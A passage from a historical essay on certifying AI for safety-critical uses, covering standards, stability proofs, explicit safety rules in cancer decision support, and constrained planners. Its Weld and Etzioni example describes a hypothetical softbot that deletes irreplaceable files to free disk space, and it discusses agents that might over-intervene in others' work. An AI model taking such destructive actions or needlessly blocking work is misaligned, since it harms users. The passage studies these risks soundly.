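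This position was sensible in 1995, but it didn't solve the problem for the most critical systems, for which Butler and Finelli had shown that testing could not establish the required failure rates. It also overlooked that even when engineers can't specify everything a network should do, they can sometimes specify a few things it must never do, as Rushby had suggested for expert systems.

### "Not recommended"

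In 1998, the International Electrotechnical Commission began to publish IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. The standard divides safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs) according to how dependable they must be. A function that runs continuously at SIL 1 may have between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. Each higher level allows a tenth as many, so SIL 4 allows between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸.

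Because testing cannot show that software meets the strictest of these figures, the committee that wrote the standard also graded development techniques. It favoured formal methods at the highest levels. For "artificial intelligence – fault correction", it made no recommendation for or against at SIL 1, and wrote "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

That verdict applies only to AI that deals with faults in a running system, and doesn't directly cover other uses, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle. Developers may still use AI to correct faults if they explain why and the safety assessor agrees. In practice, though, an assessor would be unlikely to be more lenient about AI that operates the controls than about AI that corrects faults.

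The committee kept the entry in its second edition in 2010, and work on a third was under way by the mid-2020s. In the meantime, engineers who wanted to certify AI had little guidance. Winfield (2017), in *Part 1: Autonomous Systems and Safety*, argued that it should be illegal to run a driverless car unless somebody had certified its autopilot as safe, and added that the standards for doing so "don't yet exist". Perez Cerrolaza and colleagues (2023) reviewed a large and scattered literature on the subject and still described reconciling AI with safety standards as an open challenge. In July 2026, in a theme issue that the Royal Society (2026) introduced, the mathematician Tamara Kolda asked whether AI is safe for safety-critical systems, which is nearly the same question Rodd had asked more than thirty years earlier.

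### The York debate

At the end of September 2000, Ken Frith wrote to a University of York mailing list on safety-critical systems. He said that clients of his company, Vega, were asking how to use everything from expert systems to neural networks in systems that affected safety. The company's usual answer was "you don't", at least for safety-critical functions. But customers increasingly wanted the extra features and were less and less willing to accept this answer. Frith feared that if safety engineers kept ignoring the problem, users would go ahead without them.

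His technical objection was to systems that keep learning. The idea of applying formal proofs to them, he wrote, "leaves me cold". He could think only of testing such a system from the outside, but if it learned something the next day, the engineers would in effect have a new, untested system.

Chris Harper, a doctoral student in robotics at the University of the West of England, replied that October with a 25-page paper, *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*. The paper began by endorsing the list's advice to anyone who had to build such a system immediately. They should first try to redesign it without AI. If the customer refused, they should isolate the AI or add conventional components that could block its actions. If that was impossible too, they should withdraw from the project. The philosopher and safety specialist Peter Ladkin had pointed out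 on the list that professional codes of practice supported withdrawing, because engineers have a duty to tell customers when something is beyond the state of the art.

The middle option has lasted best. Elektra's safety bag had already paired a complicated channel with a checker, although there the rules did the checking. Rushby, who had tried to prove properties of expert systems in the late 1980s, reached a similar conclusion decades later. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the principle that engineers need a near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves. They consider this infeasible for AI and machine learning, so they look for ways to rely on the AI as little as possible.

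The list also discussed an experiment with automated cars. Nancy Leveson, the software-safety pioneer, had ridden in one at a demonstration on a straight, closed stretch of American highway. The car suddenly turned left, and the safety driver had to grab the wheel. He explained that a shadow perhaps four inches wide had confused the vision system. When the passengers asked what would happen in a tunnel or under a bridge, he said the developers hadn't tackled that yet. Leveson later sat on the committee that recommended ending the programme.

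### Proving the wrong thing

Harper thought formal methods had trouble with AI because they help engineers express a design precisely and turn it into a program without introducing mistakes, but don't determine what the system should do. To build a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, engineers first need a theory of how aircraft move and what counts as a dangerous approach. Harper called this theory the "natural science" of the problem, and the work of writing it down and implementing it the "design science".

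He illustrated the imbalance with a paper by Leveson and her colleagues on this kind of collision-avoidance system. By his count, they spent about 20 pages on the specification language and 5 on aircraft collisions. He admitted that this was a crude measure, and a paper about a specification language would naturally spend most of its pages on it. But it is hard to avoid his broader point that engineers could take the missing theory from physics for an aircraft, but had no comparable theory for an intelligent machine.

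Harper also thought that safety engineers were demanding the wrong kind of certainty. A proof that a program matches its specification holds as long as neither changes, whereas a theory about the world can only survive repeated tests. Airliners use flight-control laws based on Newton's mechanics, and nobody considers them unsafe because relativity is more accurate. He argued that engineers should likewise not reject a useful theory of intelligent behaviour merely because nobody can prove it.

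The comparison slightly overstates the case for AI. Newton's mechanics has survived more than three centuries of tests, and engineers know roughly where it stops working. No theory of robot behaviour in 2000 had anything like this record. Harper recognised the difficulty and asked the safety community to discuss how much testing such a theory would need before anybody relied on it, but he did not suggest a figure.

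### Where one in a billion came from

Harper also took apart the number that had done so much to discourage people from using untestable software. European advice on certifying large aircraft derived the limit of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour as follows. There was about one fatal accident for every million flying hours. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. If an aircraft had roughly a hundred system failures that could each cause an accident, each one could have a share of

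(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

This calculation assumes that pilots fly the aircraft and its systems carry out their commands. The pilots deal with the weather, the runway and other traffic, so accidents from those causes are counted in the other nine-tenths. An automatic system that makes its own decisions takes over part of that work. If it misjudges a crosswind, the accident is not a pilot's error, and the division into a tenth and nine-tenths no longer makes sense. Harper suggested that regulators might have to reconsider the argument, and he doubted whether anyone could ever claim 10⁻⁹ for the behaviour of an intelligent flight controller.

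A machine that replaces a pilot has to avoid far more kinds of accident than a hydraulic pump does, which makes the task harder. But human pilots do not come close to 10⁻⁹, so requiring that figure might keep a machine that would save lives out of use. The calculation cannot determine how much safer than a person the machine should be.

### The landing at Warsaw

The doubt about 10⁻⁹ rested partly on an accident on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in bad weather and ran off the end of the runway. The A320's wheel brakes and spoilers, panels on the wings that help to slow the aircraft, stay off until sensors on the landing gear detect enough weight to indicate that the aircraft has settled on the ground. In Harper's account, air traffic control had given the pilots the wrong wind speed and direction, so they landed too fast and with the aircraft banked. The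 wings were still producing lift, and the weight rested unevenly on the wheels. By the time the brakes and spoilers came on, too little runway remained.

Harper did not think the braking logic was at fault. If the wheels had braked while they carried unequal weights, the aircraft might have swerved off the side of the runway, which could have been just as bad at that speed. Holding the brakes off also left the pilots able to take off again. He concluded that a system can make the right decision and still have an accident if the disturbance from its surroundings is too large. There may therefore be a limit to how safe engineers can make an autonomous system, even if they remove every error from its decisions.

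He proposed using this limit to decide when to stop improving the software. Suppose conditions beyond the system's tolerance cause one accident per million hours, and internal failures cause one per ten million. The total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ accidents an hour. Making internal failures a hundred times rarer lowers the total only to 1.001 × 10⁻⁶. At that point the engineers would do better to make the system tolerate worse weather.

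The accident supports a weaker conclusion than the one Harper drew. He says in a footnote that he took his account from websites and his memory of press reports. Even if every detail is right, somebody chose how much weight the sensors had to detect before the brakes could work, and a different choice would have shifted the balance between the risks of overrunning the runway and swerving off it. Engineers who share Leveson's view of accidents would probably call this a mistaken requirement, the same kind of fault that made the level-crossing barriers rise too early. How far a designer is responsible for an accident in bad weather depends on which conditions the designer was supposed to foresee.

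Later standards give this kind of accident its own category. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022 that complements the older rules about component failures. The standard covers risks from systems that work as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities, or that people misuse in foreseeable ways.

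### Stability as a safety proof

Harper wanted a kind of proof that would make the limits on the surroundings explicit. He found it in control theory, in a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. If a ball in a bowl keeps losing energy wherever it is, it must end up at the bottom, and we can know this without calculating its exact path. To prove that a system is stable, an engineer looks for a quantity that behaves like the ball's energy: zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves.

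Take a car that should stay in the middle of its lane. Let x be its distance from the centre in metres, positive to the right and negative to the left. The controller steers the car back at a speed of half that distance per second, while the wind pushes it sideways at a speed d. The distance then changes at the rate

dx/dt = −0.5x + d.

For the "energy", choose V = x². It changes at the rate

dV/dt = 2x(−0.5x + d) = −x² + 2xd.

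Without wind, dV/dt is −x², which is negative unless the car is already in the centre, so the car always returns there. If the wind never pushes the car faster than 0.2 metres per second in either direction, dV/dt is at most −x² + 0.4|x|, which is negative whenever the car is more than 0.4 metres from the centre. A car that starts within 0.4 metres of the centre can therefore never move further out than that. The condition "x is between −0.4 and 0.4" is an invariant, like the one for the water tank, except that it holds at every instant, not just after each step.

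The engineer can also use the proof to work out how much wind the car can take. If the car leaves its lane at 0.8 metres, the same calculation guarantees safety for any push up to 0.4 metres per second. A steady push of 0.6 would carry it to 1.2 metres, even with the steering working perfectly. Harper saw the same situation in the Warsaw landing, but here the engineer can state in advance how strong a push would cause it. With records of how often such winds occur, the engineer can also estimate the remaining risk.

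Harper planned to use this mathematics on *behaviour-based* robots. Earlier robots had built a symbolic model of their surroundings, made a plan from it, and carried it out. They coped with plain blocks in a plain room, but outdoors they often froze while they revised the model, or bumped into things because it was out of date. They also mistook shadows for changes in an object's shape, which reminded Harper of Leveson's car. Behaviour-based robots have no central model. Each module handles one task, such as avoiding obstacles, and reacts directly to the sensors it needs, while modules for more ambitious tasks can override the simpler ones. Jonathan Connell had built one that wandered around a busy office collecting empty drink cans.

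Control engineers usually apply Lyapunov's method to a controller that already exists. Harper proposed to start with the method's energy-like function and derive the module from it, so that each module would be stable by construction. His first attempt had not been very successful, but by October 2000 he had an improved version working in a simulation of a pole balanced on a moving cart. He planned to move on to laboratory robots and then model helicopters, and thought industrial use might be ten years away. *Designing intelligent control systems for safety critical applications* (Harper and Winfield, 2006) presented a full design method that stated safety properties as Lyapunov stability and proved them from the mathematics of the system's motion. Harper and Winfield also argued that behaviour-based systems were less complex, which would let engineers analyse possible failures in more depth.

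The method improves on the earlier proofs about expert systems because it includes the machine's physical surroundings and quantifies what they may do. But control theorists know that switching between two stable modules can produce an unstable system, so the engineer has to prove that the switching is safe as well as that each module is stable. For example, one module might bring the machine back to its target along a path that first swings wide to the north, and the other along a path that first swings wide to the east. If control passes between them at the wrong moments, each swing can begin where the last one was widest, and the machine moves further and further from its target.

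The proof also depends on an accurate estimate of the car's position. If a shadow makes the vision system place the lane's centre two metres too far to the left, a stable controller will still steer the car out of its lane. An engineer could treat the error as another disturbance, but would then need a limit on its size. Setting that limit for a vision system that has to recognise roads in all kinds of light brings back the specification problem that Morgan and Austin described.

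Stability proofs partly answered Frith's question for neural networks. In 2018 *AI and safety*, a message to another mailing list for safety engineers, described NASA flight experiments with controllers that could keep a damaged aircraft flying. According to the message, engineers might be able to assure a neural network used in such work if it finished its training before the flight and they could work out the Lyapunov functions, but they still could not assure one that kept learning in flight.

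Harper did not recommend stability proofs for programs that have no position or speed to keep within bounds, such as one that advises a doctor. He thought the older, symbolic kind of AI might still be the better choice for these. Developers could write "safety" and "risk" into the program's knowledge as explicit concepts, and investigators could then trace why it had made an unsafe decision. He referred readers to *Safe and Sound*, a book Fox had just published with Subrata Das, for how to do this.

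## Explicit safety rules in medical decision systems, 1992 to 2000

Fox and Das developed many of the ideas in *Safe and Sound* during the 1990s at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, where they and their colleagues were building programs to advise on patient care. Rushby had wanted engineers to prove in advance that an expert system could never fail in certain disastrous ways. The London group also wanted to build knowledge about safety into the program itself, so that it could recognise dangerous treatments while helping a doctor decide how to treat a patient.

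Much of this work belonged to the Rigorously Engineered Decisions (RED) project. A British government programme on safety-critical systems funded it, with a budget of £1.3 million over three years, according to the news site Tech Monitor. The Cancer Research Fund would build a program for managing cancer patients, and Lloyd's Register one for assessing the safety of ships and nuclear power stations. Researchers at Queen Mary and Westfield College studied how a program could represent general ideas such as "fail-safe", and a software company, Integral Solutions, hoped to license the resulting tools. A law firm, Masons, looked into who could be sued if the advice went wrong.

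The project had three aims. The first was to study applications in which safety mattered and extract general rules for reasoning about safety. The second was to define a decision procedure exactly, so that a program could apply those rules whenever it made a choice. The third was to adapt the formal methods of software engineering to specify and verify knowledge bases.

### Intrinsic and consequential safety

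Fox, Hammond and colleagues explained in *Expert systems for safety-critical applications* (1994) that the third aim could deal with only part of the problem. They distinguished *intrinsic safety*, the integrity of the knowledge base and the program that uses it, from *consequential safety*, which concerns the advice the program gives. Even if a knowledge base contains no demonstrable errors and the program works as intended, the advice can still be dangerous because medical knowledge is incomplete and often uncertain.

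Hammond, Harris and colleagues note in *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support* (1994) that doctors always give the cancer drug taxol before another drug, cisplatin, because the reverse order can cause a severe shortage of white blood cells. They cite a trial published in 1991. A program finished a year before that trial was published, and which allowed either order, could have recommended the dangerous one even if every rule in it agreed with the medical literature of the day and a proof showed that it applied the rules perfectly.

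A better proof would not have helped. Engineers could have added "never recommend a dangerous combination" to the specification, but they could not have proved that the system followed this rule without a list of dangerous combinations, and the only source for that list was the same literature. Harper later made much the same complaint about robots.

Fox had already named both concerns in the title of a 1993 paper, *On the soundness and safety of expert systems*, which Hammond and colleagues cited for a more general discussion. In 1992, he and Paul Krause had explained that a *sound* system rests on a well-developed and justified theory of how to make decisions, the theory Fox had asked for in his 1990 editorial. Fox also wrote a 1993 editorial, *Decision-Support Systems as Safety-Critical Components*, subtitled "Towards a Safety Culture for Medical Informatics".

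### From a goal to a commitment

The theory starts by defining when a program needs to make a decision. In *Qualitative frameworks for decision support*, Fox and Krause (1992) say this happens when the program has a goal and finds more than one way to meet it, a situation they call a dilemma.

Their example is Fred Smith, a young patient who has stomach pain after meals and is losing weight. The program's goal is to explain these symptoms. It searches its medical knowledge for possible causes and finds two candidates, stomach cancer and a stomach ulcer, so it has a dilemma. It then looks up what information helps settle a diagnosis and finds that Fred's age, his appetite and an endoscopy would be relevant. His youth counts against both candidates but suggests a third, a duodenal ulcer, which is more common in young people. His appetite is normal, which counts against cancer.

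The program stores each argument in three parts: the claim, a sign that shows which way the argument points, and the grounds for it. Keeping the grounds lets a doctor see why the program favours an option, and lets the program drop an argument if one of its assumptions turns out to be false. In its simplest form the sign has four possible values. An argument can support a claim, oppose it, confirm it or eliminate it. In *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems* (1991), Fox and Krause use these signs to sort the candidates:

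- A candidate is *conceivable* if no argument eliminates it.
- It is *possible* if it is conceivable and at least one argument supports it.
- It is *plausible* if it is possible and no argument opposes it.
- It is *confirmed* if it is conceivable and at least one argument confirms it.

Before the endoscopy, Fred's case looks like this:

| Diagnosis | For | Against | Status | Share of arguments in favour |
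|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach cancer | symptoms | age, appetite | possible | 1/3 |
| Stomach ulcer | symptoms | age | possible | 1/2 |
| Duodenal ulcer | age | none | plausible | 1 |

The last column ranks the candidates in the simplest way. It puts the duodenal ulcer first because of a single argument, which shows why Fox and Krause did not want a program to commit to an option merely because it had the best score. They suggested stricter conditions, such as waiting until no further information could change the ranking, or accepting a diagnosis only if it explained all the symptoms. The program might also find that the choice made no difference, since the same drugs treat both kinds of ulcer. In Fred's case the endoscopy finds nothing and rules out all three diseases, so the program prescribes antacids for the symptoms. Fox and Krause admitted that nobody really understood what general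 conditions should justify a commitment.

Counting arguments ignores how strong they are, but Fox had some evidence that this mattered less than people expected. In 1980 he and two colleagues compared a program that calculated probabilities with one that used rules such as "if the patient is elderly and has lost weight, then maybe cancer". They tested both on the records of about 400 patients, each with one of five digestive conditions. Both programs diagnosed about 70 percent of the patients correctly, but the one with rules used only half as much information about symptoms.

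A later simulation by Chard gave a similar result, except for diseases that affected 3 percent of patients or fewer. He thought that a program without numbers would do just as well if its builders could ensure it caught these uncommon diseases. That proviso matters a great deal for safety, because a rare disease that the program misses may kill the patient.

### Rules from cancer protocols

Choosing a treatment follows the same steps as choosing a diagnosis, but a mistake can directly harm the patient. RED's researchers therefore wanted the program to check a treatment against explicit safety rules before anyone committed to it. Hammond, Harris, Das and Wyatt looked for such rules in cancer protocols, the detailed plans that doctors follow in clinical trials, and discussed them with doctors and pharmacists. They published their analysis as *Safety and decision support in oncology* (1994)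 and gave four of the rules in a shorter companion paper.

Cancer clinics had good reason to want help. A single clinic might be using 40 protocols, each 30 to 50 pages long. The dose that works against a tumour is usually close to the dose that endangers the patient, and people had died after receiving the wrong dose of a drug in the fluid around the spine. The four rules, somewhat simplified, are:

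| General rule | Example |
|---|---|
| If a necessary treatment has a hazardous effect, add a compatible treatment that helps to avoid it. | Give folinic acid to limit the damage that methotrexate does to bone marrow. |
| If it is hazardous to carry out a necessary treatment incorrectly, warn the staff. | Infuse piroxantrone slowly, because of the risk of seizures. |
| Do not add a treatment that worsens a hazardous effect of a necessary one, if there is an alternative that does not. | Avoid the antibiotic gentamicin during and just after treatment with cisplatin. |
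| Do not add a treatment that makes a necessary one less effective, if the patient can do without it or there is an alternative. | Avoid aspirin with interferon. Indomethacin does not have the same effect. |

Rules this general save much work. A hundred drugs make 4,950 pairs, and somebody writing specific warnings would have to consider each one. With the third rule, the builders only need to record what each drug does, and the program can work out which pairs are dangerous, including pairs nobody has thought about.

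This works only if the danger follows from what is known about each drug separately. A simple list of side effects would not have revealed the danger of giving cisplatin before taxol. Some instructions are just facts that the builders have to enter one at a time. Hammond and colleagues mention one cancer medicine that staff must shake before use and another that they must not shake.

They thought other fields could reuse the rules because the wording does not mention medicine. But each field would still need its own list of hazards, even one that seems as harmless as file management. In 1994, Weld and Etzioni worried that a software agent might delete irreplaceable files to free up disk space.

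### How a rule changes a recommendation

Suppose a patient is receiving cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the kidneys. The chemotherapy has lowered her white cell count, and she has caught an infection. Two antibiotics would work against the bacteria, gentamicin and another that is easier on the kidneys. The clinic has more experience with gentamicin, so gentamicin has two supporting arguments and the other drug has one. If the program merely counted the arguments in favour, it would recommend gentamicin.

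Before anyone commits to this choice, the program checks it against the third rule:

1. Cisplatin is a necessary part of the plan.
2. Cisplatin can damage the kidneys.
3. Kidney damage is potentially hazardous.
4. Gentamicin makes kidney damage worse or more likely.
5. There is an alternative to gentamicin without this effect.

All five conditions hold, so the program rejects gentamicin and recommends the other antibiotic. The rule works as a veto, like the rules in Elektra's safety bag, so the number of arguments for gentamicin makes no difference.

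The group's prototype for cancer clinics, OaSiS, proposed treatment from the protocol, and the doctor could then change the proposal. The third and fourth rules checked these changes, so the program would have raised the objection when a doctor tried to add gentamicin.

Under the fifth condition, the rule no longer applies if the patient is allergic to the other antibiotic and there is no third, so the program accepts gentamicin without warning the doctor. Giving it may well be the right decision, since an untreated infection could kill her. But the danger to her kidneys is as great as before, and the doctor needs a warning even more. The builders would have to write a separate rule to provide one.

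The safety rules also rely on the same medical knowledge as the rest of the program. They can catch a danger that is in the knowledge base but that the program failed to account for when choosing a treatment. If nobody knows that a drug damages the kidneys, the third rule cannot stop a doctor from combining it with cisplatin. Explicit rules therefore reduce the problem of consequential safety without solving it.

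Hammond and colleagues found other instructions that did not fit their rules. One protocol said that doctors should not treat a high level of bilirubin, which can be a sign of liver trouble, as a reason to reduce a patient's dose of etoposide. Doctors could still change the dose for other reasons, and the group had not decided how to represent this kind of instruction. They also realised that highly trained doctors might find automatic guidance patronising.

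### A logic for obligations

OaSiS stored its rules as statements of the form "A is true if B, C and D are true", which a computer can process efficiently. But this form did not capture the order of events, and it did not distinguish what a doctor must do from what a doctor may do. Das and Fox had published a richer logic in 1993, called *L*safe, and the group was experimenting with it. It adds these operators to ordinary logic:

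| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [SAFE]a | Action a is safe. |
| [AUTH]a | Action a is authorised. |
| [RECO]a | The program can recommend action a. |
| [PREF](a, b) | Action a is preferable to action b. |
| [OBLG]p | Action or property p is obligatory. |
| [t₁, t₂]p | Property p is true, or somebody carries out action p, from time t₁ to time t₂. |

The authorisation operator comes closest to permission. It differs from the safety operator because a drug may be safe for a patient even though the trial's protocol does not allow it. The list has no operator for belief, which the decision procedure handled through arguments for and against each claim. Fox and his colleagues later added beliefs and goals to the same logical framework.

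The most interesting operator is the one for obligation. Krause, Hesketh and Robertson (1997), in *Reliable and accountable system design*, give its definition, which in ordinary notation is

[OBLG]p ≡ (¬p → hazard).

In words, p is obligatory if leaving p undone leads to a hazardous state. Suppose a protocol requires staff to give a patient fluids before chemotherapy, and they forget. If the program treats "the patient has had fluids" as a fact, a report that the patient has had none contradicts it, and in ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction. The program can instead treat the fluids as an obligation, accept the report that nobody met it, and conclude that the patient is in danger.

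The conditional "if p is false, there is a hazard" has to hold in every situation the protocol permits, not only in the one that actually occurred. In elementary logic, it counts as true whenever p is true, so under that reading anything the staff did would become obligatory.

Das gave the example of an age limit in a cancer trial. Doctors may have practical reasons for admitting a patient outside the limit, so the program should be able to represent that patient and mark the situation as unsafe, but it should never accept a patient with a negative height. As Hammond, Sergot and Wyatt point out in *Safety reasoning in medical decision support* (1996), doctors need not follow every guideline rigorously, but they do have to follow a trial's protocol to keep the results scientifically valid or the patients safe. A program can represent flexible guidelines as recommendations and protocol requirements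 as obligations.

The time operator deals with dangers that last only a moment. Krause and colleagues illustrate it with a simplified version of real accidents in which a radiotherapy machine severely burned several patients, some of them fatally. The machine had a low-power mode, which aimed the beam straight at the patient, and a high-power mode, which required a lead shield in between. The software repeatedly checked the settled state of the machine, but after a rare sequence of commands the high power could come on just before the shield was in place. The missing requirement is that, for all times t₁ and t₂,

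[t₁, t₂]high_power → there are times t₃ and t₄, with t₄ < t₁, such that [t₃, t₄]close_shield and [t₄, t₂]shield_closed.

So if the power is high from t₁ to t₂, the machine must have finished closing the shield at some earlier time t₄, and the shield must stay closed until t₂.

A program could convert formulas about time, safety, recommendation and authorisation into ordinary first-order logic and reason with them. In general it could not do this for obligations or preferences, so the operator that expressed the most about safety was also one of the hardest to use in a working program. Krause and colleagues liked the logic and thought that engineers could use it to state the requirements of other safety-critical systems, but in 1997 nobody had tried its special operators on anything except clinical protocols. They also warned that model checking a detailed design against this kind of logic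 would be practical only for fairly small specifications.

### PROforma and *Safe and Sound*

Das, Fox and their colleagues extended the decision procedure so that a program could also plan and carry out what it had decided. They called this the domino model and wrote a programming language for it, which became PROforma. PROforma describes medical care as a network of four kinds of task. A *decision* chooses between options using arguments, an *enquiry* asks for information, an *action* does something such as ordering a drug, and a *plan* groups other tasks together. Each task can have conditions that must be true before it starts. For example, a chemotherapy plan might contain an enquiry for a blood count, a decision about the dose, and an action to give the drug, which cannot start until the blood count is available.

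Fox and Das presented the language and the theory behind it in *Safe and Sound*, published in July 2000. The second of the book's three parts covers safety and hazard management. In *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (2001), a message announcing the book to researchers, Fox wrote that he and Das had wanted tools with a formal foundation strong enough to give "some guarantees of quality and integrity". This is a modest claim, and it concerns the tools more than the advice.

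The ideas spread to some extent. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes a project that planned to build a system for cancer protocols from the domino model and the safety rules of Hammond and his colleagues, which the database calls "safety axioms". PROforma became an open standard in 2003, and commercial tools used it. Fox later reported in a retrospective, *The CREDO stack*, that family doctors in New Zealand routinely used PROforma programs for common conditions such as childhood asthma, and that Britain's National Health Service ran a symptom checker built with the language.

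### What the trials measured

Fox also wrote that every trial of a PROforma program so far had shown a measurable benefit. The best-documented example is a program for diagnosing suspected breast cancer. *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services* (Patkar, Hurt and colleagues, 2006) reports a test of it with 24 breast clinicians from British hospitals, who worked both with and without the program. They departed from the guidelines 60 times out of 120 without it and 16 times with it.

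That is a large difference, and the crossover design makes it unlikely that the better clinicians happened to have the program. But Fox and other members of his group were among the investigators, and a departure from a guideline does not necessarily harm the patient. Two earlier trials on Fox's list, one on prescribing and one on family histories of cancer, used simulated cases. The trials are good evidence that the programs helped doctors follow guidelines. None of them compared a program with explicit safety rules to the same program without them, so they provide little evidence about whether RED's central idea prevented accidents. In 1994 Hammond and colleagues expected OaSiS to begin a preliminary trial in a cancer clinic soon, but Fox's list does not include it.

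Other developers' doubts were mostly practical. *Lung Cancer Assistant*, a 2014 paper on a program for lung cancer teams, reports that the software for running an earlier PROforma system was proprietary and no longer actively supported. PROforma also could not connect to an external ontology, a structured vocabulary that records, for instance, that lung cancer is a kind of cancer. Fox himself thought that the language's decision model needed improvement, and that research on argumentation had advanced since he and his colleagues designed it.

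By 2003 Fox was also more cautious about formal methods. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2003), he and Thomson say that formal specification and verification are difficult, that few people have the skills, and that the extra cost could discourage companies from making useful medical products. They recommend matching the effort to the risk, so that a program that might recommend a harmful drug gets much more scrutiny than one whose misuse could not affect anybody's health. For the riskier programs they propose a systematic search for hazards, a written safety case, and, where practical, a "guardian" function that monitors the program in use and intervenes if a decision looks inappropriate or nobody has dealt with a hazard.

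Fox and Thomson still thought it worthwhile to check a medical knowledge base automatically for gaps and contradictions, but said that nobody could prove it clinically complete or objectively correct. Legal liability, the question RED had given to its lawyers, was also unsettled. Fox and Thomson knew of no court ruling anywhere on who was liable for a program's bad advice. They expected courts to hold suppliers to a duty of care, and warned that disclaimers would give suppliers little protection.

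## Planning agents with proved safety constraints, 1991 to 2000

The London group's cancer program proposed a treatment, and a doctor decided whether to give it. Other researchers in the 1990s were working on programs, most of them planners, that would carry out their own decisions, often with nobody watching. A planner may find a sequence of actions that nobody has thought of, so its builders cannot approve each plan in advance, but they can state what no plan may do and make the planner reject any plan that does it.

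### An order to free some disk space

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagine a "softbot", a program that carries out orders on a computer. Its user tells it to bring disk use below 90 percent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files without first copying them to tape. In another example, a robot told to fill a pothole does so but leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway. The title refers to the rule in Isaac Asimov's stories that a robot may not injure a human being, even when ordered to.

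Weld and Etzioni settled on a narrow language with two kinds of constraint after considering two broader approaches. The first gave the agent a score for every state of the world, but the agent would then have to look for the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every possible plan. The second made the agent prove in a general logic of time that each action was harmless, which would take far too much computation.

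The first kind is called *dont-disturb*. For the softbot, it might read

dont-disturb(on_tape(f) ∨ is_file(f)),

where ∨ means "or". The statement in brackets says that f is on tape or still exists on the disk. Call this statement C(f). Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and Wⱼ the state after its j-th action. A plan with n actions satisfies the constraint if, for every f,

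C(f) is true in W₀ → C(f) is true in Wⱼ, for every j from 1 to n.

Under a *dont-disturb* constraint, the agent must not cause new violations, but it does not have to repair old ones. If the constraint protects a user's files from other readers and one file is already readable, the agent can leave it that way. These constraints also never conflict with each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. Rules that require something to be true can conflict, and no program can always tell whether a set of such rules is contradictory.

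The planner enforces the constraints while it is building the plan. Before adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. If the softbot deletes paper.tex, the file no longer exists, which violates the constraint unless the paper is on tape. The planner then has four possible responses:

- *Disavow* the effect if it was already true at the start. This does not help here, because paper.tex exists.
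- *Confront* the effect if it occurs only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false. If a command deleted only files marked as temporary, the planner could first remove the mark from paper.tex. The ordinary delete command has no such condition.
- *Evade* the violation by making another part of the constraint true. Here, the planner can copy the file to tape first.
- *Refuse* to add the action, and look for another way to reach the goal.

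The softbot can back up the paper before deleting it, or find something else to delete. If every plan would violate a constraint, it should refuse the order. Each comparison is quick, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. The effect on total search time is harder to predict, because constraints eliminate some plans early, but the planner may have to search much longer for a safe one, or may never stop.

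The second kind of constraint, *restore*, covers changes that the agent can undo later. If C(f) is true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the user's order requires otherwise. For example, a softbot that searches old mail may uncompress the files as long as it recompresses them afterward. *Dont-disturb* constraints therefore take priority over orders, which take priority over *restore* constraints.

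The planner first finds a safe plan and then adds clean-up goals, dropping any it cannot achieve. It also checks the clean-up actions, since wiping a kitchen counter can put crumbs on a clean floor. But because it ignores mess in the first phase, it may choose a plan that makes a permanent mess when another plan would have made none. Weld and Etzioni had not encountered this problem in the cases they investigated, mostly because the actions were easy to reverse.

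### What counts as harm

Neither constraint defines harm, so somebody still has to list what the agent must protect, and mistakes in that list can be easy to miss. The tape constraint, as written, only requires a file to exist, so a softbot could free almost the entire disk by emptying every file. The rules for cancer drugs had a similar weakness, since they could catch only the dangers that somebody had recorded.

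Weld and Etzioni left several other problems open. A strict ranking does not allow trade-offs, so keeping a single unimportant draft would outweigh an urgent need for disk space. Some orders also require the agent to use things up, as making an omelette uses up eggs. They suggested a constraint requiring the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but the planner might have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least.

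Asimov's law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni considered extending their constraints to other people's actions, much as a computer asks whether you really want to delete all your files. But the agent does not know what other people are trying to do, and might tidy up while they are still working. It might also spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent instead of doing useful work. Weld and Etzioni expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying.

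The guarantee also holds only in a very simple world. The agent must know everything relevant about the initial state, every action must work as expected, and nobody else may change anything. If a colleague wipes the tape between the backup and the deletion, the softbot destroys the only copy even though its plan was provably safe. Weld and Etzioni considered how to relax these assumptions the most important question they had left open.

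### When doing nothing is dangerous

In a world where only the agent causes change, it can always stay safe by doing nothing. This isn't true of a boiler, which may explode while its controller waits. DeCoste's *Toward a Qualitative Theory of Safety Control*, which appeared three years before Weld and Etzioni's paper, sorts the states of such a system by what will happen if nobody intervenes:

- A *negative* state contains the disaster itself, such as an explosion.
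- A *dangerous* state can lead to a negative state without anyone doing anything.
- A *doomed* state is a dangerous state from which the controller can no longer prevent the disaster.
- A *safe* state is one that is not dangerous.

DeCoste wanted the controller to work out when a disaster was possible and when to act. Simulating every possible future would take too long, so he assumed the system starts in a safe state. The controller only has to consider what has changed since the last safe state. If none of the changes could push the system towards a disaster, the new state is safe too. Otherwise, the controller simulates what may follow.

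If the state is dangerous but not doomed, DeCoste thought the controller should often wait until just before it becomes doomed. The danger may pass by itself, and early intervention could interfere with the system's normal work. In a doomed state, the controller should still try to delay the disaster in case outside help arrives.

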